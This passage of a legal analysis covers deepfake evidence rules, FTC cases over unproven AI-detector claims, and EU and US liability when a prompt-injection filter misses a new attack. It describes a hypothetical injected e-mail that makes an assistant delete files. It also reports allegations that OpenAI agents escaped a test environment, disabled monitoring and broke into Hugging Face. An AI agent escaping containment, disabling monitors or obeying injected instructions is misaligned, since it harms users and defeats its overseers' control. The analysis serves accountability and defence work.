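None of these courts had to rule on a detector's score. The closest ruling is *State v. Puloka* (2024), in which a Washington court excluded a video that a defence expert had sharpened with AI software. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* reports that the expert admitted under questioning to not knowing which videos the software was trained on. The court didn't apply *Daubert*, because Washington's test is whether the relevant scientific community accepts a method. Still, an expert would need to know a detector's training data to tell a court which generators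 it wasn't trained on.

Prosecutors may need detectors too. In September 2026 a New Hampshire jury acquitted the defendant in the state's first deepfake prosecution. *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) uses the case to illustrate how hard it is to prove that content came from AI. A detector result strong enough to start an inquiry under draft Rule 901(c) might fall far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. If a detector result multiplies the odds that a recording is fake by 15, it raises a 20% probability to 79%, which leaves a 21% chance that the recording is genuine.

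### Canada

Canadian courts have also rejected unsupported claims of deepfakes. In *R. v. Flett*, the defendants argued that Snapchat videos of them waving a handgun were fake. The judge found that they were only raising the "spectre of AI" and relied on testimony that the people in the videos looked as the defendants did when police arrested them. In *R. v. Medow*, the court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving, but not that anyone had altered the police body-camera footage.

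The Canadian Judicial Council, a body of senior judges, has since published guidance that follows the same approach. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that judges should decide deepfake claims from the rest of the evidence, without accepting a claim just because the technology exists or dismissing it without considering it. The guidance isn't binding and creates no new test for detectors.

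Ontario is closer than the US federal courts to adopting specific rules. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has sent proposals to the attorney general. Under the version released for consultation in 2025, a party could challenge the authenticity of AI-generated or AI-altered evidence. The court would then exclude it unless the other party showed that its value as proof probably exceeded its prejudicial effect. The test in the US draft Rule 901(c) is only whether the recording is probably authentic. Suppose a judge thought a shocking video was 60% likely to be genuine. The judge would have to find it authentic under the US draft, but could exclude it under the Ontario proposal if it was likely to prejudice the jury more than it proved.

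The Toronto Lawyers' Association replied that Ontario's existing rules could already handle AI evidence, much as critics of the US drafts have argued. But the proposals also cover AI results in expert reports and require disclosure of the system and how its developers trained it. If a court applied that requirement to a deepfake detector, a customer whose vendor kept its training data secret could be unable to use the score.

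## US Federal Trade Commission cases against unproven detection claims

A vendor can break the law by advertising unproven claims about a detector, even if no attack ever gets past it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices, and in 2024 and 2025 it settled with three companies over detection claims. IntelliVision said its face recognition could distinguish a real face from a photo or video, Evolv said its scanners found weapons, and Workado said its software recognised AI-written text. The FTC compared each claim with the tests the company had when it made it.

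### The reasonable-basis test

The FTC (1984) set out the legal test in a policy statement on advertising. An objective claim about a product, such as "blocks 99% of attacks", implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it, and customers would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller had none. A seller without a reasonable basis therefore breaks the law as soon as the advertisement appears. The FTC doesn't have to show that an attack succeeded or that anyone lost money.

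Proof obtained later doesn't undo the violation. If a vendor advertises a 99% detection rate in January and first tests the detector in June, the January advertisement was unlawful even if the test measures exactly 99%. The FTC might choose not to pursue a claim that proved true, or it might impose a narrower order.

A seller whose advertisement mentions tests must have at least the evidence mentioned. If it mentions none, the FTC weighs the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount of evidence experts consider reasonable. For a filter guarding an AI assistant that can move money, a false claim could be costly, and replaying a few thousand stored attacks is cheap, so a vendor would have little excuse for skipping that test. A months-long campaign by paid attackers is much more expensive, so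 whether a vendor needs one would depend more on what it claims and what experts expect. For claims about safety features, the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires scientific evidence.

Approval from an industry's self-regulation group doesn't automatically protect a seller, because the FTC makes its own judgement about each advertisement.

### IntelliVision and the word "cannot"

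IntelliVision's face recognition software controlled access to a home security system and a smart-home panel. From late 2018, the company claimed on its website that its anti-spoofing technology "ensures the system cannot be fooled by a photo or video image". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, IntelliVision didn't have enough testing to support this unqualified claim, and its tests hadn't compared how well the technology worked for different demographic groups.

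The FTC didn't describe those tests or allege that anyone had fooled the software. It didn't need to, because hardly any test could support the word "cannot". Even if the software rejected a long run of photos, the rule of three would only give an upper limit on the miss rate for similar photos. It would be much easier to defend a claim that states the types of photo and video tested, the number of attempts and the number accepted, as the liveness test standards allow.

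IntelliVision also claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. The variants may help with training, but they don't add new people to the training data.

IntelliVision also claimed that its software had "zero gender or racial bias". Andrew Ferguson, then one of the five commissioners, argued in a statement published with the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) that "bias" has several possible meanings. Because IntelliVision hadn't specified one, he argued, it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation. One such interpretation was equal error rates for all groups, and the software's error rates differed between groups.

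The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that advertises protection against "unseen attacks". If the vendor had tested only against new examples of known attack families, it would have to say so, because a customer could reasonably expect the claim to cover new families too.

### Evolv and the sensitivity setting

Evolv's walk-through scanners use electromagnetic fields and AI to look for weapons. According to the FTC, they were in more than 800 schools in 40 US states. The FTC alleged that Evolv advertised the scanners as detecting all weapons without flagging harmless belongings. Evolv also said that schools would need fewer staff than with metal detectors, cutting labour costs by 70%.

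In October 2022, a student at a New York school carried a seven-inch knife through one of the scanners, and someone used the knife to stab a student. Officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which is equivalent to lowering a detection threshold. Gizmodo, citing the FTC, reports that the false alarm rate doubled to 50%. If that is the share of harmless people who set off the scanner, staff at a school with 1,000 students would have to check about 500 every morning.

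*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the FTC's allegation that the scanners didn't reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity. At higher settings they detected them more reliably, but the false-positive rate rose to as much as 50%. The advertisements therefore combined the detection rate of a sensitive setting with the false-positive rate of a less sensitive one. Reporting both rates at the same fixed threshold would have revealed the problem.

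In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to catch more knives. It warned customers that the scanners would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need more staff. It also advised schools to install conveyor belts so staff could divert harmless items by hand. These measures undercut the savings Evolv had advertised.

Results from actual use are hard to compare with such claims. In a New York subway trial reported by the digital rights group EFF, 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives. The false-positive rate was about 4%, but if each knife set off one alarm, only about 9% of alarms were for knives. The detection rate is unknown because the figures don't include knives that the scanners missed.

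The FTC also objected to how Evolv described a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security. Evolv called the centre a "fully independent third party". According to Ferguson, the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, had worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and had sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. A buyer therefore needs to know who designed a test, who ran it and who could edit the report.

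### Workado and a different kind of text

Workado, formerly Content at Scale, sold an AI text detector, mainly to marketers and other writers. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and other programs. The company said it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Workado, the company's detector was a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis, and Workado did no training of its own. The students had trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They then tested it on separate data and published results for academic and ordinary text.

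| Students' test | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on non-academic text | 74.5% |
| AI-written non-academic text detected | 53.2% |

Workado advertised the first figure to customers who mostly submitted the second kind of text. On that text, 25.5% of the answers were wrong, compared with 1.7% for the first kind. Workado hadn't run its own tests on marketing text, and the students hadn't trained the model on text from GPT-4, Claude or Bard. The students' academic result may have been sound, but it didn't support Workado's claim.

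The FTC's press release calls 53% the detector's "accuracy rate" on general text, and Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025) repeats the mistake. The 53% is the detection rate, which doesn't count human-written text. If the 53.2% and 74.5% came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector would have wrongly flagged only about 4% of human texts. A flag would then multiply the odds of AI authorship by about 13, while a clean result would only halve them.

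The FTC also wrote that the detector would do "barely better than a coin toss" for customers checking whether their AI-written marketing would be detected. The comparison is fair for those customers, who submit only AI-written text, but not for a teacher checking essays, because a coin toss would also flag half of the students who wrote their own essays.

### What the orders accept as evidence

Each settlement led to an order that restricts the company's future claims. The definitions of adequate evidence come from the FTC's *Decision and Order* for IntelliVision, its *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) for Evolv, and its *Decision and Order* for Workado.

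| | IntelliVision | Evolv | Workado |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Tests only | Tests, research or other expert evidence | The same, but scientific evidence where appropriate |
| Who tests | Qualified people | Qualified people | Qualified people |
| Method | Generally accepted by experts | Generally accepted in the profession | Generally accepted in the profession |
| How much evidence | Enough to support the claim | Sufficient quality and quantity | Sufficient quality, quantity and timeliness |
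| Test records | Methods, results, images, people and whether the tests covered liveness | No itemised list | Protocols, data, overlap with training data and fit with expected use |

All three orders require testing "conducted and evaluated in an objective manner by qualified persons". None sets a sample size or pass mark, or requires tests on new attack families or by attackers who adapt to the detector. The testers can work for the seller. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit to independent testing. The FTC declined, replying that its order was already adequate and that a company's evidence could include independent tests.

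The requirement for a generally accepted method could still lead to harder tests. If security experts agree that a prompt filter needs an adaptive test, a seller under such an order couldn't rely on a fixed list of old attacks. But if most experts still accept random splits, the seller could use one too. A seller also needs much less evidence to claim that a filter "caught 95% of the attacks in this public collection" than to claim that it "stops new attacks".

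Workado's order comes closest to requiring tests on new material, because the company must have timely evidence each time it repeats a claim. If Workado tests its detector on text from every major chatbot in March and another major chatbot appears in June, the March test no longer supports a claim in July that the detector works on all major chatbots. The order also covers products that detect AI-made images, so the same problem would arise with a new image generator.

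The FTC could also use the records to identify a weak test. Workado has to document how it kept training and test data apart and why the test data suit the detector's expected uses. A random split with no duplicates might satisfy the first requirement, but Workado would struggle to explain why research abstracts represent marketing copy. IntelliVision and Workado must also keep evidence that contradicts their claims, which makes it harder to disclose only the best of several test results.

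### Settlements and later policy

None of the companies admitted or denied the allegations, except for the facts needed to establish jurisdiction. The FTC brings a case when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, which is not a finding that the company did so. A federal magistrate judge signed the Evolv order in December 2024, but both sides had agreed to it and there was no trial. The FTC issued the other two orders itself. The cases therefore produced no ruling on whether tests with known attacks can support a claim about new ones.

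PYMNTS reports that Evolv said it would let a limited number of schools cancel their contracts. The option applied to contracts from April 2022 to June 2023. It excluded schools that had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days, bought 15 or more, or added scanners more than 45 days after installing the first ones. Those schools had presumably had more chance to see how the scanners performed. The title of Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* suggests that many schools kept their scanners. Workado had to tell its customers by e-mail, in wording set by the FTC, that it had stopped making the accuracy claims.

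Schools that cancelled owed Evolv nothing for later periods, but the order gave them no refunds. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak opposed the cancellation option, arguing that the FTC couldn't obtain it under the law it had used. Ferguson supported the option but said it was "on the very edge" of the agency's authority. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that this law lets the FTC stop current or future violations but not recover money for past ones. A customer who wants compensation for a missed attack usually has to seek it through other legal means.

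The FTC made the IntelliVision order final in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025). Ferguson had become chairman by the time the agency finalised the Workado order in August 2025. In July 2025, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review its past AI cases and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel orders that unduly burden innovation. In December 2025, the agency cancelled its order against Rytr, whose AI software could write product reviews. Unlike the three detector cases, which concerned sellers' unproven claims, the Rytr case concerned how customers might misuse a tool. Ferguson had opposed the Rytr case from the start, but he supported the anti-spoofing charge against IntelliVision "without reservation".

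## Who pays when a detector misses a new attack

People who sue over a missed attack face different rules in the European Union and the United States about what they must prove and which losses they can recover.

Suppose a vendor sells a prompt-injection filter to a software company, which builds it into an AI assistant that manages people's files. The assistant goes on sale in Germany in January 2027. Three months later, someone e-mails its users an instruction hidden in a way that no earlier attack has used. The filter scores the e-mails far below its threshold and lets them through, and the assistant deletes the files of households and small businesses. Under the new EU rules, a household has a good chance of compensation without showing that anyone was careless, while a business will depend mostly on its contract.

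### Which losses the EU rules cover

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, even if they took every care. It counts software as a product, including AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet. As corrected by the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), it covers products that first go on sale or into use after 8 December 2026. Older detectors stay under the 1985 rules unless an update changes them so much that they count as new products.

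Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Loss in the example | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|
| A family pays a specialist to recover its photos | Yes |
| A family restores its photos free from a backup | Usually no loss to compensate |
| A designer loses files used for both work and private purposes | No |
| The assistant also forwards private e-mails to the attacker | Not by itself, though data protection law may help |
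| The software company refunds customers and loses sales | No |

Any professional use of data rules out compensation (third row). Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) mistakenly applies the rule for physical property, describing data as covered unless people use them exclusively for work.

Even a valid claim may bring little compensation. Permanently lost family photos, for example, have little market value, and national law determines how they are valued and whether the owner can also claim for distress.

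If the filter made the assistant defective, the family can claim the full amount from either the software company or the filter's vendor. Whichever pays can try to recover money from the other, but if the vendor is a small firm, the software company may have waived that right by contract. If the filter is free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, its developer isn't liable, but the software company still is. An insurer that has compensated the family can take over the family's claim.

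### National laws

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had adopted its law by June, and that other countries' drafts differed even though the Directive mostly forbids stricter or looser national rules. Germany published its law on 27 October. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government expected to meet the deadline. If a country misses the deadline, a customer there generally can't sue a private company on the basis of the Directive alone, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as possible.

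Each country's own law still governs claims based on carelessness. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software as a product, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

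### When a missed attack makes a product defective

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, taking into account how the manufacturer presented the product and how people will foreseeably use it. If the product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm or a prompt filter is, the court must also consider any failure to prevent it.

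One missed attack doesn't automatically make the filter defective, because the court weighs the failure along with other circumstances. The vendor can point out that no filter catches everything, and that a better filter on the market doesn't by itself make an older one defective. But under EU law, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line in the instructions about "novel attacks" would not settle whether the filter is defective.

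The family will probably find it easier to show that the assistant was defective. It can argue that nobody expects an assistant to delete a household's files because a stranger sent an e-mail, however well the filter scored, so it doesn't need to prove what detection rate a filter should have. Even an excellent filter would not fully answer the claim, because the software company could have required the user's confirmation before any large deletion.

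### Disclosure and presumptions

The family has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. It knows that the files disappeared after an e-mail arrived, but the companies hold the test results and the filter's scores. Once the family has presented enough facts to make its claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may also have to compile documents from its data, such as a table of detection rates by type of attack. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective.

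German courts can also order disclosure from suppliers, software providers and public authorities that aren't parties to the case, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If the family sues only the software company, the court could still seek the vendor's test records. The vendor may be able to withhold trade secrets, and the court doesn't presume a defect if a non-party refuses to disclose. For sensitive material such as training data, the court can first appoint an expert to assess how much needs to stay secret.

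Disclosure may not be enough, because a family can't be expected to explain why a neural network gave an e-mail a score of 0.01. If proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, the family only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely, and the court then presumes it. The defendant can rebut this presumption, for example with logs showing that the user approved the deletion.

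### The attacker and the missing update

The companies can't reduce what they owe the family by blaming the attacker. Under the Directive, liability stays the same when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The family's own carelessness can reduce the award, for instance if they ignored an update that would have stopped the attack.

Under European Union product liability rules, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That argument fails if the defect lies in software under the manufacturer's control, or in the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The manufacturer is liable for the consequences of not supplying such updates, even though these rules impose no general duty to supply them.

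Suppose researchers publish a new attack on 1 March, the vendor could retrain its filter within a week, and e-mails using the attack arrive on 1 April. The vendor would have trouble blaming the attack's novelty. If the e-mails instead arrive on 1 March, before anyone has published the attack, the vendor has to rely on a different defence.

### Could anyone have discovered the defect?

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, so a vendor can't use the defence just because it hadn't read the research. Whether the defence covers a new attack depends on what the court identifies as the defect.

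The vendor will define the defect narrowly, as the inability to recognise this particular way of hiding an instruction, a method nobody had seen before April. Everyone knows that filters miss some attacks, just as software has bugs, but a developer can't work out what to repair from that alone. If such general knowledge were enough to defeat the defence, hardly any security vendor could use it, and the EU presumably didn't intend to exclude a whole industry without saying so.

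The family will argue that the defect is the filter's poor detection of unfamiliar attacks. By January 2027 this weakness was well documented in tests that left whole types of attack out of training and in the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues. The vendor could have run similar tests on its own filter. The Directive also refers to whether the *defect* could be discovered, and a vendor can discover that a filter generalises badly without predicting the next attack.

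*A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case under the 1985 rules, supports the family. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors knew that some blood was infected but had no test to find out which. The High Court held that the defence didn't protect a producer against a known risk, even if nobody could detect it in a particular bag. The decision doesn't bind EU courts, and a filter differs from blood because attackers look for its flaws. But under the new Directive, the defence still depends on whether anyone could discover the defect, not on whether anyone could have avoided it.

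The same research could help the vendor on the earlier question of whether the product was defective. If everybody knows that filters miss new attacks, perhaps nobody is entitled to expect a filter to catch them. The blood case may also answer this argument, because the court held that the public could still expect clean blood when only the medical profession knew of the risk. Buyers of an assistant are in a similar position, since few of them read papers on prompt injection.

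The family's definition seems better where an affordable test would have revealed the weakness before the sale. The vendor's case is stronger if it ran good held-out and adaptive tests, the filter did well on them, and the attack used a route that no known test could have covered. The defence depends on what was known when the product went on sale or while it was under the manufacturer's control, and a vendor that can still send updates keeps that control. A court may therefore hold the vendor to what researchers knew in April rather than in January.

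Countries may also keep existing laws that deny the defence, or deny it for particular types of product if the public interest justifies this. No court has applied the new version yet.

### Negligence in the United States

In an American negligence case, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the loss. A defendant may escape liability if a third party's unforeseeable crime led to the loss, but usually not if the defendant was careless precisely in failing to guard against that kind of crime. A filter's vendor would struggle to argue that prompt injection was unforeseeable, since its product exists to stop it. It could argue only that this form of the attack was unforeseeable, and courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not its exact details.

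Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't decide the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, which would have received storm warnings. Few tugs carried them, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a vendor that tested its filter only on a random split couldn't rely on its competitors having done the same if a test on held-out attacks was cheap and would have revealed the weakness.

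### California's suit against OpenAI

California is making a similar argument about foreseeability. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack in which the company's AI agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in an exploitable environment without proper oversight.

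The state relies heavily on OpenAI's own statements and records. In its complaint, it says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also cites the company's report that agents had disabled monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the attorney general accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped, after warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

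OpenAI has said that its agents used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. The attack was hard to foresee if the court requires knowledge of that specific vulnerability, but the earlier incidents are strong evidence for the state if the court asks only whether an agent might find some way out. Similarly, when a filter's vendor calls an attack new, it could mean that the specific method was unknown or that the general kind of attack was.

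OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. This may help the company a little as evidence of industry custom, but a problem that every laboratory has identified is also foreseeable. OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that the company denies stonewalling the investigation and says no other incident it has found was as severe.

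IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, unfair competition under state law and public nuisance, rather than negligence or product liability. California wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $200,000 per defendant, though it could count differently. The orders could therefore matter much more than the fines. No court has ruled on any of the allegations, and a decision may have little bearing on detectors, since the harm came from the company's own agents and not from an outsider who got past a filter.

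### The cost of a lower threshold

Hand gave courts a way to think about reasonable care in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), which concerned a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore and later sank. If P is the probability of an accident, L the loss and B the burden of a precaution, then failing to take the precaution is negligent when

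B < P · L

For a threshold, B is the cost of the extra false alarms and P · L is the reduction in expected losses. In an example with invented numbers, the assistant's users receive a million documents a year, of which 200 carry a new kind of injection. Each false alarm costs $2 in time and delay. One in ten missed attacks destroys data, causing an average loss of $25,000.

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Cost of false alarms | Detection rate, new attacks | Expected loss |
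|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1% | $20,000 | 40% | $300,000 |
| Lower | 3% | $60,000 | 60% | $200,000 |
| Lowest | 10% | $200,000 | 65% | $175,000 |

Moving from the current threshold to the lower one costs $40,000 and saves $100,000, so keeping the current one looks negligent. Moving from there to the lowest threshold costs another $140,000 and saves only $25,000, so reasonable care doesn't require it.

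The result depends on which test supplied the detection rates. On known attacks, the filter might catch 98% at the current threshold and 99% at the lower one. Lowering the threshold would then save only $5,000 a year, and the vendor could argue that its threshold was sound. A claimant's expert would respond with the rates for attack families left out of training. Future attacks may not resemble those families either, but the gap between $5,000 and $100,000 is large enough that a careful vendor would have tested the filter on them.

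Whether a threshold is negligent also depends on other precautions. Suppose a confirmation step before large deletions costs users $30,000 a year in lost time and prevents nine out of ten losses. At the current threshold, the step would save $270,000. Once it is in place, lowering the threshold would save only $10,000, so the current threshold would no longer be negligent. The claimant may then have a stronger case against the company that left out the confirmation step than against the filter's vendor. If customers set their own thresholds, as Google lets them do, the vendor may also argue that the decision was theirs.

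Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody knows P for an attack that doesn't exist yet. The formula is most useful for showing which numbers the parties dispute.

### Product liability and contract limits

American claimants may also sue under product liability, but courts disagree about whether software is a product. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI includes two counts of product liability and two of negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Even if a court treats software as a product, many states judge a design by whether a reasonable alternative existed, so the parties would again argue over the costs and benefits of a better filter.

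For a business customer, the contract may matter more than any of this. In the EU, a contract can't limit what a manufacturer owes an injured individual under the Directive, but companies can limit what they owe each other. In the United States, the economic loss rule often stops a company from using a negligence claim to recover purely financial losses that its contract covers. Courts disagree on whether deleted data count as a financial loss or damaged property.

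Delta Air Lines' suit against the security company CrowdStrike shows how these limits work. A faulty CrowdStrike software update in July 2024 led Delta to cancel 7,000 flights, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The contract capped liability and excluded indirect losses. In May 2025 a Georgia judge rejected Delta's attempt to avoid the economic loss rule, as Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports. But the judge let Delta try to prove gross negligence, a much more serious lack of care than ordinary negligence. The judge cited Delta's allegation that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*.

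That ruling only allowed the claim to continue, and it concerned a broken update rather than a missed attack. The closest parallel for a filter vendor would be releasing a retrained version without rerunning the old tests. If the new version missed attacks that the previous one caught, the vendor would find it much harder to defend skipping those tests than failing to detect an attack nobody had seen.

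### What a certificate is worth as a defence

A certificate doesn't give the vendor immunity in either system. In an American negligence case, it is evidence that the vendor took care, but only for the attacks, detector version and threshold that the laboratory tested.

Under the EU rules, careful testing is not a defence in itself, because liability doesn't depend on fault. Courts consider compliance with safety law, among other circumstances, when judging whether a product is defective. But compliance excuses the manufacturer completely only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect, which would be unusual. The vendor might have this defence if a law forced it to use the weak threshold, but not if the law merely permitted it.

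Breaking a safety rule affects a case more than following one does, because the court presumes a defect if the family shows that the product violated a mandatory requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage. Once Article 15 of the AI Act applies, a breach of its cybersecurity requirement might create that presumption for a filter inside a high-risk system. Failing a voluntary standard wouldn't, though the failed test could still be evidence.

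A certificate can even hurt the vendor. Advertising the filter as "certified against prompt injection" may raise the level of safety the public can expect. A court could also order disclosure of the laboratory's full report, which may show that the vendor knew about a weak result for one attack family. A certificate would help the vendor's defense most if it covered attack families the vendor hadn't seen and recorded what the vendor did about the failures.

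### How test logs help or hurt

Test logs are the vendor's best evidence for the development risk defence. Records of a serious search help show that nobody could have discovered the weakness. The logs should record which attack families the testers left out, how many queries the adaptive attackers had, and when they stopped. They should also show how often the same search finds weaknesses in detectors known to have them.

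The same logs can defeat the defence. If a test in December found that the filter caught 10% of instructions hidden in documents, and the vendor released it in January claiming a 97% detection rate, a court will easily find that the weakness was discoverable. In a negligence case, the logs would show that the vendor knew of the risk and might support a claim of gross negligence.

Skipping tests does not make a vendor safer under the Directive, because the standard is what anyone could have discovered, not what the vendor knew. A lack of testing also helps claimants in the United States, as Delta's case shows. Destroying records is worse, because an American court can penalise a vendor for doing so once litigation is likely, and an EU court can presume a defect if the vendor fails to disclose evidence it has. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging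 Face attack, according to Myrow.

The filter's score for the e-mail that led to the deletion may show whether the threshold caused the loss. Suppose the threshold was 0.50 and a reasonable vendor would have set it at 0.30. If the e-mail scored 0.41, the lower threshold would have stopped it. If it scored 0.01, like most of the missed attacks that Biswas examined, the filter would have let it through at either setting, so a negligence claim based on the threshold would fail. The family would then need to show that better training or a confirmation step would have prevented the deletion.

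To settle that question, the vendor has to keep the exact version of the filter, its threshold and the scores it gave. Someone must also keep the e-mail so that an expert can run it through the filter again. Storing every user's mail would create a privacy risk, so an operator could keep scores for all messages but full text only for a short period, and extend that period for the affected accounts as soon as a customer reports a loss.
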